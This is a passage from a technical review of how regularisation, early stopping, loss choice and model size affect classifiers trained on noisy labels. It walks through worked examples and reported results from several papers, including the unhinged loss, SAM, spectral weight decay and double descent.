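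The proof assumes that the inputs have bounded length. For the support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, the equivalence with averaging is exact once the penalty strength λ is at least R², where R is the length of the longest input. The machine's loss is max(0, 1 − m), which falls in a straight line until the margin m reaches 1 and is flat beyond that. A penalty this large keeps all scores between −1 and 1, so the margin never exceeds 1 and the loss stays linear. With the logistic loss and other curved losses, the classifier only approaches the averaging classifier as λ grows without limit.

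Much less regularisation is enough on Long and Servedio's four examples. With γ = 0.05 and 20% noise, logistic regression classifies all four correctly once λ exceeds about 0.003. Tuning on noisy labels could find such a value, because a perfect classifier would agree with 80% of those labels and the failed one with only 50%. Long and Servedio's negative result therefore does not show that a tuned L2 penalty fails.

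van Rooyen and colleagues also propose using the straight line itself as the loss, 1 − m, which makes averaging exact at any penalty strength. They call it the unhinged loss. It is immune because its values for the two possible labels, 1 − s and 1 + s for a score s, always add up to the same constant. If they add up to c, an example's expected loss under noise is

(1 − ρ)ℓ + ρ(c − ℓ) = (1 − 2ρ)ℓ + ρc

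where ℓ is its loss with the correct label. Noise rescales and shifts the loss of all classifiers in the same way, so the best one is still the best. Losses with this property are called symmetric. Apart from rescaling and shifting, the straight line is the only convex loss that has it.

### Robust does not mean accurate

van Rooyen and colleagues call a learner robust if symmetric noise leaves its clean accuracy unchanged, for every dataset and every noise rate below one half. By this definition, a classifier that answers "fox" to everything is perfectly robust. The definition compares a learner only with itself.

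Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, built a dataset on which the averaging classifier does no better than guessing even with clean labels. All the true labels are again +1, and the weights (1, 0) classify every example correctly. A quarter of the examples lie at (1, 0), a quarter at (γ, √(1 − γ²)) and half at (γ, −2γ), for any positive γ below 0.0901. With γ = 0.05, the averaged weights are about (0.29, 0.20). They give the examples at (0.05, −0.10) a score of 0.05 × 0.29 − 0.10 × 0.20, which is slightly below zero, so the classifier mislabels half of the dataset.

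Averaging fails here because an example's influence depends on its length, not on whether the classifier still gets it wrong. The long example near (0, 1) pulls the average upwards even after its own score is well above zero. Most losses flatten out at large margins, which gives examples that are still misclassified relatively more influence. But this also lets mislabelled examples gain influence late in training.

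Adding noise to this dataset would not make the averaging classifier any worse, so the example is consistent with the robustness theorem. Van Rooyen and colleagues had given a similar example in an appendix. They had also shown that the squared loss, another robust choice for linear models, fails on the original four examples with clean labels whenever γ is below 1/12.

For any fixed penalty strength, it is easy to construct a dataset on which the learner fails. If all the inputs in the 2021 example shrink towards the origin, every score approaches zero, and a learner with any fixed λ above zero starts to behave like the averaging classifier. With no penalty, the learner fails on the 2010 dataset. So no single setting is both accurate and immune on every dataset, and the penalty has to suit the data.

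Long and Servedio note that averaging nevertheless works reasonably well on natural data. They relate this to naive Bayes, a simple method that models each class as a cloud of points. When the classes are round clouds of similar spread, the line between their centres is the right direction along which to separate them.

In experiments by van Rooyen and colleagues, the averaging classifier resisted label noise but was not always more accurate than logistic regression. On handwritten zeros and sevens, its error was at most 2% with up to 40% of the labels flipped, while that of logistic regression rose to 31%. On a dataset of DNA sequences, the averaging classifier's error stayed at 19% as noise rose from zero to 30%. Logistic regression's error rose from 4% to 14% over the same range but remained lower throughout. The averaging classifier had the lower error only at 40% noise, with 22% against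 28%. The paper describes tuning only the threshold between the classes, so these experiments do not show how the averaging classifier compares with well-regularised rivals.

### Penalising the outputs

An L2 penalty on the weights keeps a linear model's scores small. In a deep network, one can penalise the scores directly. *An Exploration into why Output Regularization Mitigates Label Noise* (Shoham, Avidor and Israel, 2021) extends the straight-line argument to such penalties and to any number of classes.

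With C classes, a network produces C scores, and its predicted class is the one with the highest score. The usual loss, cross-entropy, converts the scores into probabilities and charges the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labelled class. When a strong penalty pushes all the scores towards zero, cross-entropy is close to a constant plus

average of all C scores − score of the labelled class

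This expression always sums to zero over all C possible labels, so the loss is symmetric. Noise that spreads evenly over the wrong classes then multiplies the expected loss by 1 − ρC/(C − 1). This factor is 1 − 2ρ for two classes, and 0.78 for ten classes with 20% noise.

Shoham and colleagues proved that this straight-line loss, combined with a quadratic penalty on the scores, is exactly robust. The result requires a model that can multiply all its scores by any positive number, which networks with an ordinary final layer can do. Cross-entropy becomes robust only as the penalty becomes infinitely strong. Their proof for linear classifiers covers the overall best solution, but their proof for networks covers only solutions near a setting where all the scores are zero.

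The theorem for networks also requires every small change in the weights to affect the scores. Many standard networks violate this, since doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving those out of it leaves the scores unchanged. The main theorems don't cover label smoothing, which replaces each label with a slightly less certain one, or penalties on confident predictions. Both push the scores to be equal to one another, not to zero, and Shoham and colleagues only sketch how the proof might be adapted.

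A more serious limitation is that the robustness theorem concerns the average loss over all possible data. On a finite training set, a network with enough capacity can choose the scores for each photograph separately. The straight-line loss with a simple quadratic penalty is then lowest when the labelled class has the highest score on every photograph, including the mislabelled ones. The penalty makes the scores smaller, but the network still memorises every label, so proving that an output penalty is robust does not guarantee that it prevents memorisation.

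### What unlimited data can do

Richer models can avoid the failure of linear ones because, under symmetric noise, a model that learns the label frequencies correctly only has to pick the most common label. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* proves that, as the dataset grows, a consistent neural network's error approaches that of the best possible classifier at any noise rate below the (K − 1)/K threshold. The theorem assumes consistency, which means that the network's estimated probability for each noisy label approaches the true frequency as the dataset grows, on average over new inputs.

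The theorem relies mainly on consistency. For a photograph that clearly shows a fox, a consistent network would estimate an 80% chance of the label "fox" in the charity's data. Earlier results establish consistency for some networks with fewer weights than training examples, and for some larger ones if the starting weights, step size and number of steps follow certain rules. Not every large network trained to convergence is consistent. In experiments by Mallinar and colleagues, the networks that memorised their labels had errors close to the noise rate even with large training sets, so they did not behave like consistent ones.

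The theorem's other requirement is symmetric noise. For two classes with error rates α and β, both below one half, a consistent network that ignores the difference can end up with an error as high as

1 + 2|α − β| / (1 − 2 max(α, β))

times that of the best classifier. If volunteers label 40% of foxes as badgers and make no errors on badgers, this factor is 5. A best possible error of 2% could become 10%. If the input always settles the class, the best possible error is zero and so is the limit with noise, although the network may need far more data to reach it.

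The paper also reports experiments with convolutional networks, the standard design for images, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their accuracy fell slowly as symmetric noise increased, until the noise rate neared 90%. When every wrong label belonged to the next class in a fixed order, the slow decline lasted only until about 50%, as expected if each class can be mislabelled as only one other. The researchers had not ensured that these networks were consistent, which suggests that the consistency assumption may be stricter than necessary. They conjecture that for general noise, methods that estimate the pattern of errors will do better than those that ignore it.

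### When nothing beats ignoring the noise

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, reach a more favourable conclusion about ignoring the noise, even when errors depend on the input. Their theory rests on relative signal strength, which measures how much of the evidence for the right class survives in the noisy labels. For two classes, let η again be the true probability of a fox and η̃ the probability of the label "fox". The relative signal strength is

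(η̃ − ½) / (η − ½)

or zero if this is negative. Under 20% symmetric noise, these probabilities were 90% and 74% for the charity's photograph, so its signal strength is 0.24/0.4 = 0.6. When volunteers mislabel 40% of foxes but no badgers, a photograph with a 70% chance of showing a fox has a strength of zero, because its labels favour the wrong animal.

With more classes, the definition compares the most likely class with each of the others. For each pair, it divides the gap between their probabilities under the noisy labels by the gap under the true labels. The strength is the smallest of these ratios. If the true class is certain and the noisy labels give it 60%, with 30% and 10% for the other two classes, both true gaps are 1. The ratios are then 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the strength is 0.3.

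Suppose the strength exceeds some number κ for all but a share ε of inputs. Zhu and colleagues proved that a learner which simply minimises its mistakes on the noisy training labels will have an expected error that exceeds the best possible by at most about

ε + (1/κ)√(V/n)

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here n is the number of examples and V measures the capacity of the model. The first term covers inputs where the labels are misleading or nearly uninformative, and more data does not reduce it. The second is the usual error from having a limited sample, multiplied by 1/κ.

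They also proved a lower bound. For any method that uses only the noisy data, there is some problem with the same ε and κ on which its expected error exceeds the best possible by at least

ε(K − 1)/K + a constant × (1/κ)√(1/n)

The proof includes a group of inputs that always carry the same label, whatever their true class. Any method has to guess that class, because the data contain no information about it. The two bounds nearly match, so ignoring the noise is close to the best strategy in the worst case. The same lower bound applies to a filter that uses only the noisy data.

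This optimality applies only to the hardest problems with a given ε and κ. A method that exploits a particular pattern of errors can do better where that pattern holds. For example, if the charity knew the volunteers' error rates for each animal, it could move the dividing line to correct for them, as Natarajan and colleagues showed. Checked labels also provide information that the lower bound does not account for.

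The upper bound requires that the model can represent the best classifier for the noisy labels and that its capacity, V, is small compared with the number of examples, n. For a network that can memorise the whole training set, V is at least as large as n, so the bound is not useful. The learner must also minimise the number of mistakes, which is computationally hard, so practical methods minimise a smooth loss instead. On Long and Servedio's four examples, minimising the number of mistakes would find the right answer, so the failure comes from substituting a convex loss.

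Zhu and colleagues also worked out exactly when noise leaves the most likely class unchanged at every input, so that the best classifiers for clean and noisy labels agree. If each input has only one possible true class, the correct label only needs to be more common than any single wrong label at every input. For the most likely class to stay the same whatever the true probabilities are, the errors at each input must be spread evenly over the wrong classes, and the correct label must keep more than a 1/K share. The noise rate can still vary between inputs. For example, the charity's volunteers could mislabel 5% of clear photographs and 40% of blurred ones without changing the most likely animal, as long as they were equally likely to mislabel a fox and a badger within each group.

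### A simple classifier on ready-made features

Zhu and colleagues split the task in two to keep capacity low without losing accuracy. A network that has learned from other data, or from pictures without labels, first converts each picture into a list of features. A logistic regression then learns from these features and the noisy labels. They chose the regression's L2 penalty and number of training steps by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data for testing. The held-out labels were noisy too. This is close to the charity's option of tuning a model and leaving the dataset alone.

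With features from DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled pictures, the classifier scored 99.3% on CIFAR-10 with clean labels. It still scored 99.1% when half the labels were wrong and 98.8% at a noise rate of 70%. At 90%, the theoretical limit for ten classes, its accuracy fell to chance.

Zhu and colleagues then used labels from human annotators. About 40% of the labels in the worst set are wrong, but the classifier still reached 95.7% accuracy, 3.5 points lower than with clean labels. They estimated that the most likely class differs between clean and noisy labels for at most about 4% of the pictures, which is consistent with that drop. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they made the estimate with the same kind of classifier, trained once on clean labels and once on noisy ones.

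On five of the six sets of human labels, the method beat the best published results that the researchers list. On CIFAR-100, it scored 83.2%, against 73.8% for ProMix, a method that looks for examples with trustworthy labels. The exception was the worst CIFAR-10 labels, on which ProMix scored higher, with 96.3%. But much of the method's advantage came from DINOv2. When the features came from a network trained only on CIFAR's images, without labels, the same classifier scored 87.8% on the worst CIFAR-10 labels and 58.0% on CIFAR-100, below all four published methods. The experiment shows that a simple tuned classifier loses little accuracy to label noise if it has excellent features, but it does not show that ignoring noise is better than handling it when both approaches start from the same features.

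The type of noise mattered as much as the theory predicts. With half of the CIFAR-10 labels corrupted, accuracy with DINOv2 features was 99.1% under symmetric noise but 74.7% under noise that depended on the image.

Capacity also mattered. In another test, Zhu and colleagues trained the whole network instead of only the final classifier. With a smaller version of DINOv2, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.1% to 98.2% when the labels were clean, but lowered it from 91.1% to 67.4% with the worst human labels.

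## How far do regularisers protect deep networks?

A deep network can still memorise the wrong labels in a finite dataset, even with a provably robust output penalty. To prevent this, a regulariser has to slow or block the fit to individual examples without stopping the network from learning patterns that many examples share. Some of these regularisers are routine parts of training, while others were designed for noisy labels.

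### Early stopping

A small linear model shows why stopping early can work. Suppose 100 photographs of foxes look much alike, and 20 of them carry the label "badger". Write "fox" as +1 and "badger" as −1, so that the average label is 0.6. Each photograph has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0.9 with every other. With squared error, gradient descent fits the average label and the departures from it at different speeds. The average has a strength of s = 100 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 90.1, because all the photographs contribute to it, while the departures have a strength of only 0.1. After t steps of size η, the model has fitted a share

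1 − (1 − ηs)^t

of each part. With η = 0.01, ten steps fit almost all of the average but only 1% of the departures. The model then gives a mislabelled fox a score of 0.58, which still means "fox". After 5,000 steps it has fitted 99% of the departures, and the same photograph gets a score of −0.99.

*Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) proves a similar result for a neural network with one hidden layer. The inputs must form tight clusters of roughly equal size, and all members of a cluster must share a true class. The hidden layer must be wide enough for the number of clusters, but its width need not grow with the number of examples. Training uses squared error and changes only the weights into the hidden layer.

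The theorem also requires that the share of wrong labels in any cluster be at most one eighth of the smallest gap between two classes, where each class corresponds to a number between −1 and 1. For foxes and badgers the gap is 2, so up to 25% of the labels in each cluster can be wrong. With ten evenly spaced classes the limit falls below 3%. Within the limit, the errors can follow any pattern. If these conditions hold, after a certain number of steps the network very probably gives the true class for every input in the clusters, including the mislabelled ones.

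The charity's overall noise rate of 20% would meet the limit, but a cluster of blurred photographs with 40% wrong labels would not. Real photographs are also unlikely to form such tight clusters. Experiments suggest that early stopping still works far outside the theorem's conditions. Li and colleagues gave random labels to half of the MNIST training digits, and an early-stopped network with 4.8 million weights still predicted the true class of nearly every training digit.

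Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, trained ResNet-34, a standard image network with 34 layers, on CIFAR-10, a harder dataset, and stopped where validation accuracy peaked. The network scored 94.1% with clean labels, 89.7% with 20% of labels wrong, and 79.1% with 60% wrong. With noisy labels, its error was much lower than the noise rate, but early stopping did not prevent the noise from reducing accuracy.

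### Staying close to the starting weights

A network has to magnify the small difference between two similar photographs to give them different labels, which takes a large change in its weights. Li and colleagues proved that if the inputs are a distance ε apart and their labels differ by δ, the weights must move at least a distance proportional to δ/ε. Memorising one wrong label in a tight cluster can therefore move the weights further than learning the true classes does.

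Hu and colleagues penalise that movement directly. If θ stands for the weights and θ₀ for their random starting values, the network minimises

½ Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + (λ²/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

where f(xᵢ) is its output for photograph i. A very wide network behaves almost like a linear model during training. For such networks, Hu and colleagues proved that training to the end with this penalty amounts to kernel regression with a fixed penalty. The network then fits a share s/(s + λ²) of each part of the labels. In the example with 100 foxes, λ² = 10 preserves 90% of the average and 1% of the departures, which is close to the result of stopping after ten steps. But the penalised network stays there however long training continues.

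They also bounded the error on clean data. For two classes with symmetric noise, leaving out constants and smaller terms, it is at most

λ√(A/n) + √ρ / ((1 − 2ρ)λ)

where n is the number of examples and A measures how complicated the true labels are for this kind of network. A stronger penalty reduces the second term, which comes from the noise, but increases the first, because the network also learns less from correct labels. With more data, λ can grow slowly so that both terms shrink, provided that A does not grow too fast.

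On two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the distance penalty gave much lower test error than unregularised training and did about as well as early stopping. For all ten CIFAR-10 classes, Hu and colleagues tested a related method that gives each training example an extra adjustable number, which can absorb part of a wrong label and is discarded after training. The method is equivalent to the penalty in very wide networks, but the ResNet-34 they used probably falls outside that theory. With 60% of the labels wrong, the method reached 82.6% accuracy at the end of training, against 79.1% for early stopping. With 20% wrong, the figures were 92.1% and 89.7%. The method's final accuracy was close to its best at any point in training, so it largely removed the need to choose a stopping point, though not λ.

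### Holding on to early predictions

Distance penalties treat all examples alike. The penalty that Liu and colleagues designed against the late switch to wrong labels instead uses the network's own early predictions for each photograph. It keeps a running average t of the predicted probabilities, updated at each step to βt + (1 − β)p, where p is the latest prediction and β is a number below one. The network minimises

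cross-entropy + λ × average of ln(1 − p·t)

where p·t is the sum, over the classes, of the predicted probability times its running average. The second term falls as the network becomes more confident in the class it has favoured so far.

Suppose the network is 90% sure that a photograph shows a fox, and the running average is also 90%. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the wrong label "badger" pushes the prediction towards "badger" with a strength of 0.9, while a correct label would push it towards "fox" with a strength of 0.1. The penalty adds a push of 0.4λ towards "fox" in both cases. With λ = 2, the net push is 0.1 towards "badger" under the wrong label and 0.9 towards "fox" under the correct one. Correctly labelled photographs therefore continue to dominate training after the network has learned them. The method relies on early predictions being mostly right, because the penalty also reinforces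 early mistakes.

In Liu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the penalty raised ResNet-34's accuracy from 87.0% to 91.2% when 20% of the labels were redrawn at random, and from 53.8% to 73.9% when 80% were. The penalty also helped under class-dependent noise. With 40% of CIFAR-100's labels corrupted in this way, accuracy was 42.7% with ordinary training and 73.3% with the penalty. The gain was smaller on Clothing1M, a set of a million shopping pictures with an estimated 38.5% of labels wrong, where accuracy rose from 69.1% to 72.9%.

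Ordinary training choices mattered almost as much as the new penalty. With 80% of the CIFAR-10 labels redrawn, changing the schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, raised the penalised network's accuracy from 73.9% to 80.7%. In another test at the same noise level, the penalty alone gave 72.5%. Adding mixup, which blends pairs of training pictures, and averaging the weights over the course of training raised this to 87.2%.

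### Label smoothing

With K classes, label smoothing replaces the label y, which is 1 for the given class and 0 for the others, with

(1 − α)y + α/K

where α sets the amount of smoothing. With two classes and α = 0.2, a photograph labelled "fox" gets a target of 90% fox and 10% badger. The network then has no reason to produce the very large scores that full certainty would require.

On average, label smoothing has the same effect on the labels as redrawing 20% of them at random, so it adds no information about which ones are wrong. As with the output penalties, a network with enough capacity can still fit every wrong label, but with 90% confidence instead of nearly 100%. Smoothing can help only by making training favour simpler fits over these.

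The evidence that label smoothing protects deep networks from label noise is mixed. *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022) cites a 2020 study by Lukasik and colleagues, who argued that smoothing partly corrects wrong labels and shrinks the weights. It also cites later work by Wei and colleagues, who found that at high noise rates smoothing flattens the predicted probabilities too much and can make a network less robust. Noise at those rates has already narrowed the gap between the classes, and smoothing narrows it further. For example, if there are two classes and 40% of the labels are wrong, a clear picture of a fox is labelled "fox" 60% of the time, and smoothing with α = 0.2 lowers the average target for "fox" to 58%.

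### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, looks for weights at which the loss stays low even after a small change to them. It minimises

max L(w + ε) over all changes ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ r

where L is the training loss and r is the size of the change. In practice, each step first moves the weights a distance r in the direction that increases the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there and then applies that gradient to the original weights. The version that resists label noise best makes a separate move for each example.

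SAM was not designed for label noise, but *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020), which introduced it, reports CIFAR-10 accuracies of 95.1%, 93.4%, 90.5% and 77.9% at noise levels of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Only one of the specialised methods in its comparison did better.

Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, found that flatness at the end of training does not explain SAM's robustness, because accuracy peaks midway and then falls. They first analysed a linear model, in which an example with margin m normally pushes the weights with a strength of 1/(1 + e^m). SAM changes this to 1/(1 + e^(m − c)), where c is r times the length of the input. With c = 1, an example the model already classifies well, at a margin of 3, pushes 2.5 times as hard as it would without SAM, while a mislabelled example at −3 pushes only 3%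 harder. Correctly labelled examples therefore dominate training for longer. As r grows without limit, all examples push equally hard, and the model becomes the averaging classifier of van Rooyen and colleagues.

But this reweighting does not explain why SAM helps deep networks. An example's gradient is the product of two factors, one that depends on how wrong the prediction is and one that describes how the output responds to each weight. Baek and colleagues applied SAM to each factor separately on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong.

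| Training method | Best accuracy on clean test labels |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.5% |
| SAM on the size of the error only | 54.1% |
| SAM on the output's response to the weights only | 69.2% |
| Full SAM | 69.5% |
| Ordinary training with a penalty on the last layers | 60.8% |

Nearly all of the gain came from the second factor. In a simple two-layer network, Baek and colleagues proved that SAM's effect on this factor is approximately that of L2 penalties on the hidden layer's outputs and the last layer's weights. Both penalties keep the scores small, so correctly labelled examples never lose all their influence and the loss on a mislabelled example cannot grow very large. Adding these penalties to ordinary training recovered about half of SAM's advantage.

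The accuracies are all low because the networks trained without augmentation, so the 17-point gain may not carry over to a well-tuned model. SAM also beat ordinary training by 8 points when the labels were clean, which suggests that part of the gain is unrelated to noise. These are the best accuracies at any point in training, so SAM still needed early stopping.

### Three routine regularisers together

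In *Unleashing the Potential of Regularization Strategies in Learning with Noisy Labels*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how well ordinary methods work without any special treatment of noise. They trained ResNet-18, a shallower version of ResNet-34, with the standard cross-entropy loss and a combination of three widely used regularisers.

The first was a sharp drop in the learning rate. In their tests, a high constant rate let the network fit correct labels while the loss on wrong ones stayed high, whereas a low rate led it to fit the wrong labels faster. They therefore started at 0.1, waited until the training loss stopped improving, cut the rate to 1% of its initial value, and cut it again a few epochs later. Lowering the rate gradually gave worse results.

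The second was augmentation at two strengths. Each batch contained two versions of every picture, one with mild changes, such as cropping and mirroring, and one with stronger changes, such as blurring, colour changes and blanked-out patches. Mild changes alone did not stop the network from fitting wrong labels, and strong changes alone slowed learning.

For the third, they kept a running average of the network's weights during training and used the averaged network for testing. The average partly reflects earlier weights, from before the network had fitted many wrong labels.

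Kang and colleagues compared the result with methods made for noisy labels, including Co-teaching and CTRR. Co-teaching is a form of filtering in which two networks choose low-loss examples for each other. CTRR, the strongest competitor, is itself a specialised regulariser.

| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | CTRR | Three routine regularisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 88.5% | 92.1% | 93.1% | 93.8% |
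| CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | 82.7% | 87.7% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric | 76.3% | 85.1% | 87.3% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | 59.3% | 44.2% | 83.7% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% class-dependent | 83.2% | 77.8% | 89.0% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 60.6% | 65.7% | 70.1% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 80% symmetric | 23.0% | 15.3% | 43.7% | 47.1% |

The routine regularisers matched or beat every specialised method in the comparison except at 80% noise on CIFAR-10, where CTRR led by 6 points. At 40% and 60% noise on CIFAR-10, their lead over CTRR was too small to be meaningful. They also scored highest on two datasets with real labelling errors. On Animal-10N, where about 8% of the labels are wrong, they scored 88.3%, against 86.7% for CTRR and 83.2% for ordinary training. On Clothing1M, the scores were 73.8%, 72.7% and 70.9%, in the same order.

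Kang and colleagues took the scores for competing methods from earlier papers, which used a slightly different network, so the comparison does not show how well Co-teaching or CTRR would do with the same augmentation and learning-rate schedule. It does show that a new method can beat ordinary training by several points and still do no better than a few standard settings.

Kang and colleagues tested all eight combinations of three regularisers (a learning-rate drop, weight averaging and augmentation) on CIFAR-100 with 80% noise. Accuracy was 31.8% with none of them, 41.2% with the learning-rate drop alone, 40.0% with weight averaging alone and 36.8% with augmentation alone. All three together gave 47.8%. The separate gains add up to about 23 points, but the combined gain was 16, so their effects partly overlap.

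### Dropping the suspect labels as well

Kang and colleagues then added a step that resembles filtering. After 100 epochs of regularised training, they made two altered copies of each picture. If the network's predictions for both copies matched the given label, they kept the label. Otherwise they dropped the label but kept the picture. They trained for another 200 epochs with MixMatch, a semi-supervised method that learns from labelled and unlabelled examples together. MixMatch guesses labels for the unlabelled pictures and trains on blends of pictures.

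This helped most when many labels were wrong. At 20% noise, accuracy rose from 93.8% to 96.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.8% to 80.5% on CIFAR-100. At 80% noise, it rose from 77.4% to 93.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.1% to 66.4% on CIFAR-100. On the worst set of human labels for CIFAR-10, the full method scored 94.8%, against 93.2% for the best competitor and 77.7% for ordinary training.

Some of the improvement may come from the longer training and from blending pictures, which is itself a regulariser, but blending alone does not seem to explain it. In earlier results that Kang and colleagues list, mixup without dropping any labels reached only 73.3% on CIFAR-10 at 80% noise. The paper is good evidence that regularisation makes many specialised methods unnecessary, but weaker evidence that a regularised network gains nothing from identifying suspect labels, because its best results came from doing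 both.

### Spectral weight decay

An ordinary L2 penalty on a deep network's weights can do very little against memorisation. In *Spectral Weight Decay* (October 2026), Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov proposed an alternative. Each layer's weights form a matrix, which is a sum of simple patterns, and each pattern has a strength called a singular value. L2 weight decay multiplies all the strengths by the same factor, slightly below one, whereas spectral weight decay subtracts the same amount from each, which reduces weak patterns by a larger proportion.

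If Z is the weight matrix after an ordinary training step, the new rule sets

W = Z − ηλUVᵀ

where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the penalty, and U and V contain the directions of the patterns in Z. Suppose ηλ = 0.01. L2 decay reduces a strength of 10 to 9.9 and a strength of 0.02 to 0.0198. Spectral decay reduces them to 9.99 and 0.01, so it barely touches the strong pattern and halves the weak one. Over many steps, the weights concentrate in fewer patterns. This could make memorisation harder, since Bathula and Joshi found that wrong labels push a network in many separate directions.

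Andriianov and colleagues tested two networks on MNIST, using only 3,000 training examples. They also tested BERT, a language model with 110 million weights, on four text datasets. BERT was pre-trained on other text, and they trained only its upper layers further. For BERT, both penalties acted on the change from the pre-trained weights, so its L2 penalty is a version of the distance penalty that Hu and colleagues studied. The table gives clean accuracy with 60% of the training labels replaced at random.

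| Model and dataset | No penalty | L2 penalty | Spectral decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network, MNIST | 45.7% | 45.8% | 63.6% |
| Recurrent network, MNIST | 51.7% | 51.2% | 65.6% |
| BERT, AG News | 44.1% | 78.4% | 81.1% |
| BERT, DBpedia | 73.7% | 96.7% | 97.9% |
| BERT, Yahoo Answers | 41.0% | 61.3% | 65.9% |
| BERT, Yelp reviews | 29.8% | 38.6% | 42.8% |

On MNIST, the L2 penalty made almost no difference, and the feed-forward network scored 17.8 points higher with spectral decay than with L2. The advantage was much smaller with less noise. At 10% noise, the feed-forward network scored 88.0% with either spectral decay or no penalty, and 86.9% with L2.

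On the text datasets, keeping the weights close to their pre-trained values provided most of the protection. Averaged over the four datasets, the L2 distance penalty raised accuracy from 47% to 69%, and spectral decay added another 3 points. These results are also the best evidence here for using the distance penalty on a large network, since Hu and colleagues had tested the penalty directly only on two-class image tasks. The penalty suits pre-trained models particularly well because their starting weights already contain useful knowledge.

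All these networks trained for a fixed number of epochs. Andriianov and colleagues ruled out early stopping on the grounds that clean validation data are often unavailable, but they used clean validation data to choose the strength of each penalty. Anyone with such data could also use them to decide when to stop training, and the experiments do not show how much spectral decay would add to early stopping.

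### Too little and too much

A poorly chosen setting can cancel the benefit of a regulariser. When Kang and colleagues cut the learning rate too early, the network had not yet learned enough and accuracy fell. Weight averaging also did worse when the average followed the latest weights too closely or too slowly. The reported gains therefore depend on good settings, and someone with only noisy validation labels may not find them.

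Regularised networks also lose accuracy under heavy noise. Their advantage over ordinary training often grows with the noise rate, mainly because ordinary training gets so much worse. With the three routine regularisers, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 74.8% at 20% noise to 47.1% at 80%. With the early-learning penalty of Liu and colleagues, it fell further, from 74.2% to 29.8%. At such noise levels, the network's early predictions are less reliable, and each class has few correctly labelled examples.

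A strong regulariser can also keep a model from learning correct labels. Suppose the data also include one correctly labelled badger that looks unlike the other badgers and has a similarity of 0.3 to each of the 100 foxes. With the distance penalty at λ² = 10, the linear model gives this badger a score of +0.08 and classifies it as a fox. Stopping after ten steps gives a score of +0.10 and the same mistake. The model fails to fit the badger's label, as it does the 20 wrong ones, because nothing else in the data supports it.

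A weaker penalty solves the problem in this case. With λ² = 1, the badger scores −0.37 and the mislabelled foxes still score about +0.45, so the model classifies all of them correctly. At λ² = 0.01, the model memorises the wrong labels. But if the badger looked as much like the foxes as they look like one another, no value of λ² could separate its correct label from their wrong ones.

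## Does a smaller model resist wrong labels better?

Choosing a smaller model is the most direct way to limit capacity. The usual argument is that a model unable to fit every label has to follow the patterns that most labels share. A decision tree, for example, sorts photographs into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions, then gives each group its most common label. A tree with 50,000 groups could give each of the charity's photographs its own group and memorise every wrong label, which a tree with 1,000 groups of 50 photographs could not do. In a group that contains only foxes, the correct labels would almost certainly outvote the wrong ones, as they do in a vote among many nearest neighbours.

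But with too few groups, the tree would mix foxes and badgers. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) describes the traditional advice as looking for a "sweet spot" between models too simple for the real patterns and models complex enough to fit accidental ones. By this reasoning, the sweet spot should move towards smaller models as the labels get worse, but experiments with very large models don't always support this.

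### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues trained a simple model on 10,000 of MNIST's handwritten digits and varied the number of features it could use. As they added features, the error on new digits fell and then rose, which the traditional view predicts. It peaked at 10,000 features, just enough to fit every training label, where the model did no better than guessing. With still more features, the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. This pattern is called double descent.

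Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose there are n examples with d independent features, and the values to be predicted contain noise with variance σ². Without a penalty, fitting the noise adds an average squared error of

σ²d/(n − d − 1) if d is below n − 1

σ²n/(d − n − 1) if d is above n + 1

With 500 examples, label noise adds an error of about σ² for 250 features, 54σ² for 490, σ² again for 1,000 and 0.11σ² for 5,000. Doubling the noise variance σ² doubles all four figures, so the peak rises the most in absolute terms. These figures leave out any error in learning the true pattern.

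When the number of features d is close to the number of examples n, the examples hardly vary in some directions, and the model needs huge weights in those directions to fit the noise. When d is much larger than n, many sets of weights fit the data exactly. The formula assumes that training picks the set with the smallest weights, which spreads the noise thinly over many features.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same pattern in deep networks. They trained ResNet-18s of different widths on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs. With clean labels, test error levelled off around the size at which a network could just fit its training set. With label noise, the error peaked instead, and did so at a larger size because wrong labels take more capacity to fit. Error fell again in networks well beyond that size, although they had memorised the wrong labels.

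Training time can have a similar effect. With 10% of the labels wrong, the error of some large networks fell, rose, then fell again to below its first minimum, so stopping at that first minimum would have been a mistake.

*Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) attributes the peak in the error curve to variance, which is how much a model's predictions change when it trains on a different sample of data. Label noise increases variance and can turn a steadily falling curve into one with a peak.

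### Tuning the penalty for each size

An L2 penalty, called a ridge penalty in linear regression, can remove the peak. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, split the error into contributions from separate directions in the data. If γ measures how much the examples vary in a direction, noise adds σ²/γ² to the error there, which is enormous when γ is close to zero. A penalty of strength λ changes this to

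σ²γ²/(γ² + λ)²

which never exceeds σ²/(4λ). The penalty also shrinks the true pattern, so it can be too strong. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, the best strength is

λ = dσ²/‖β‖²

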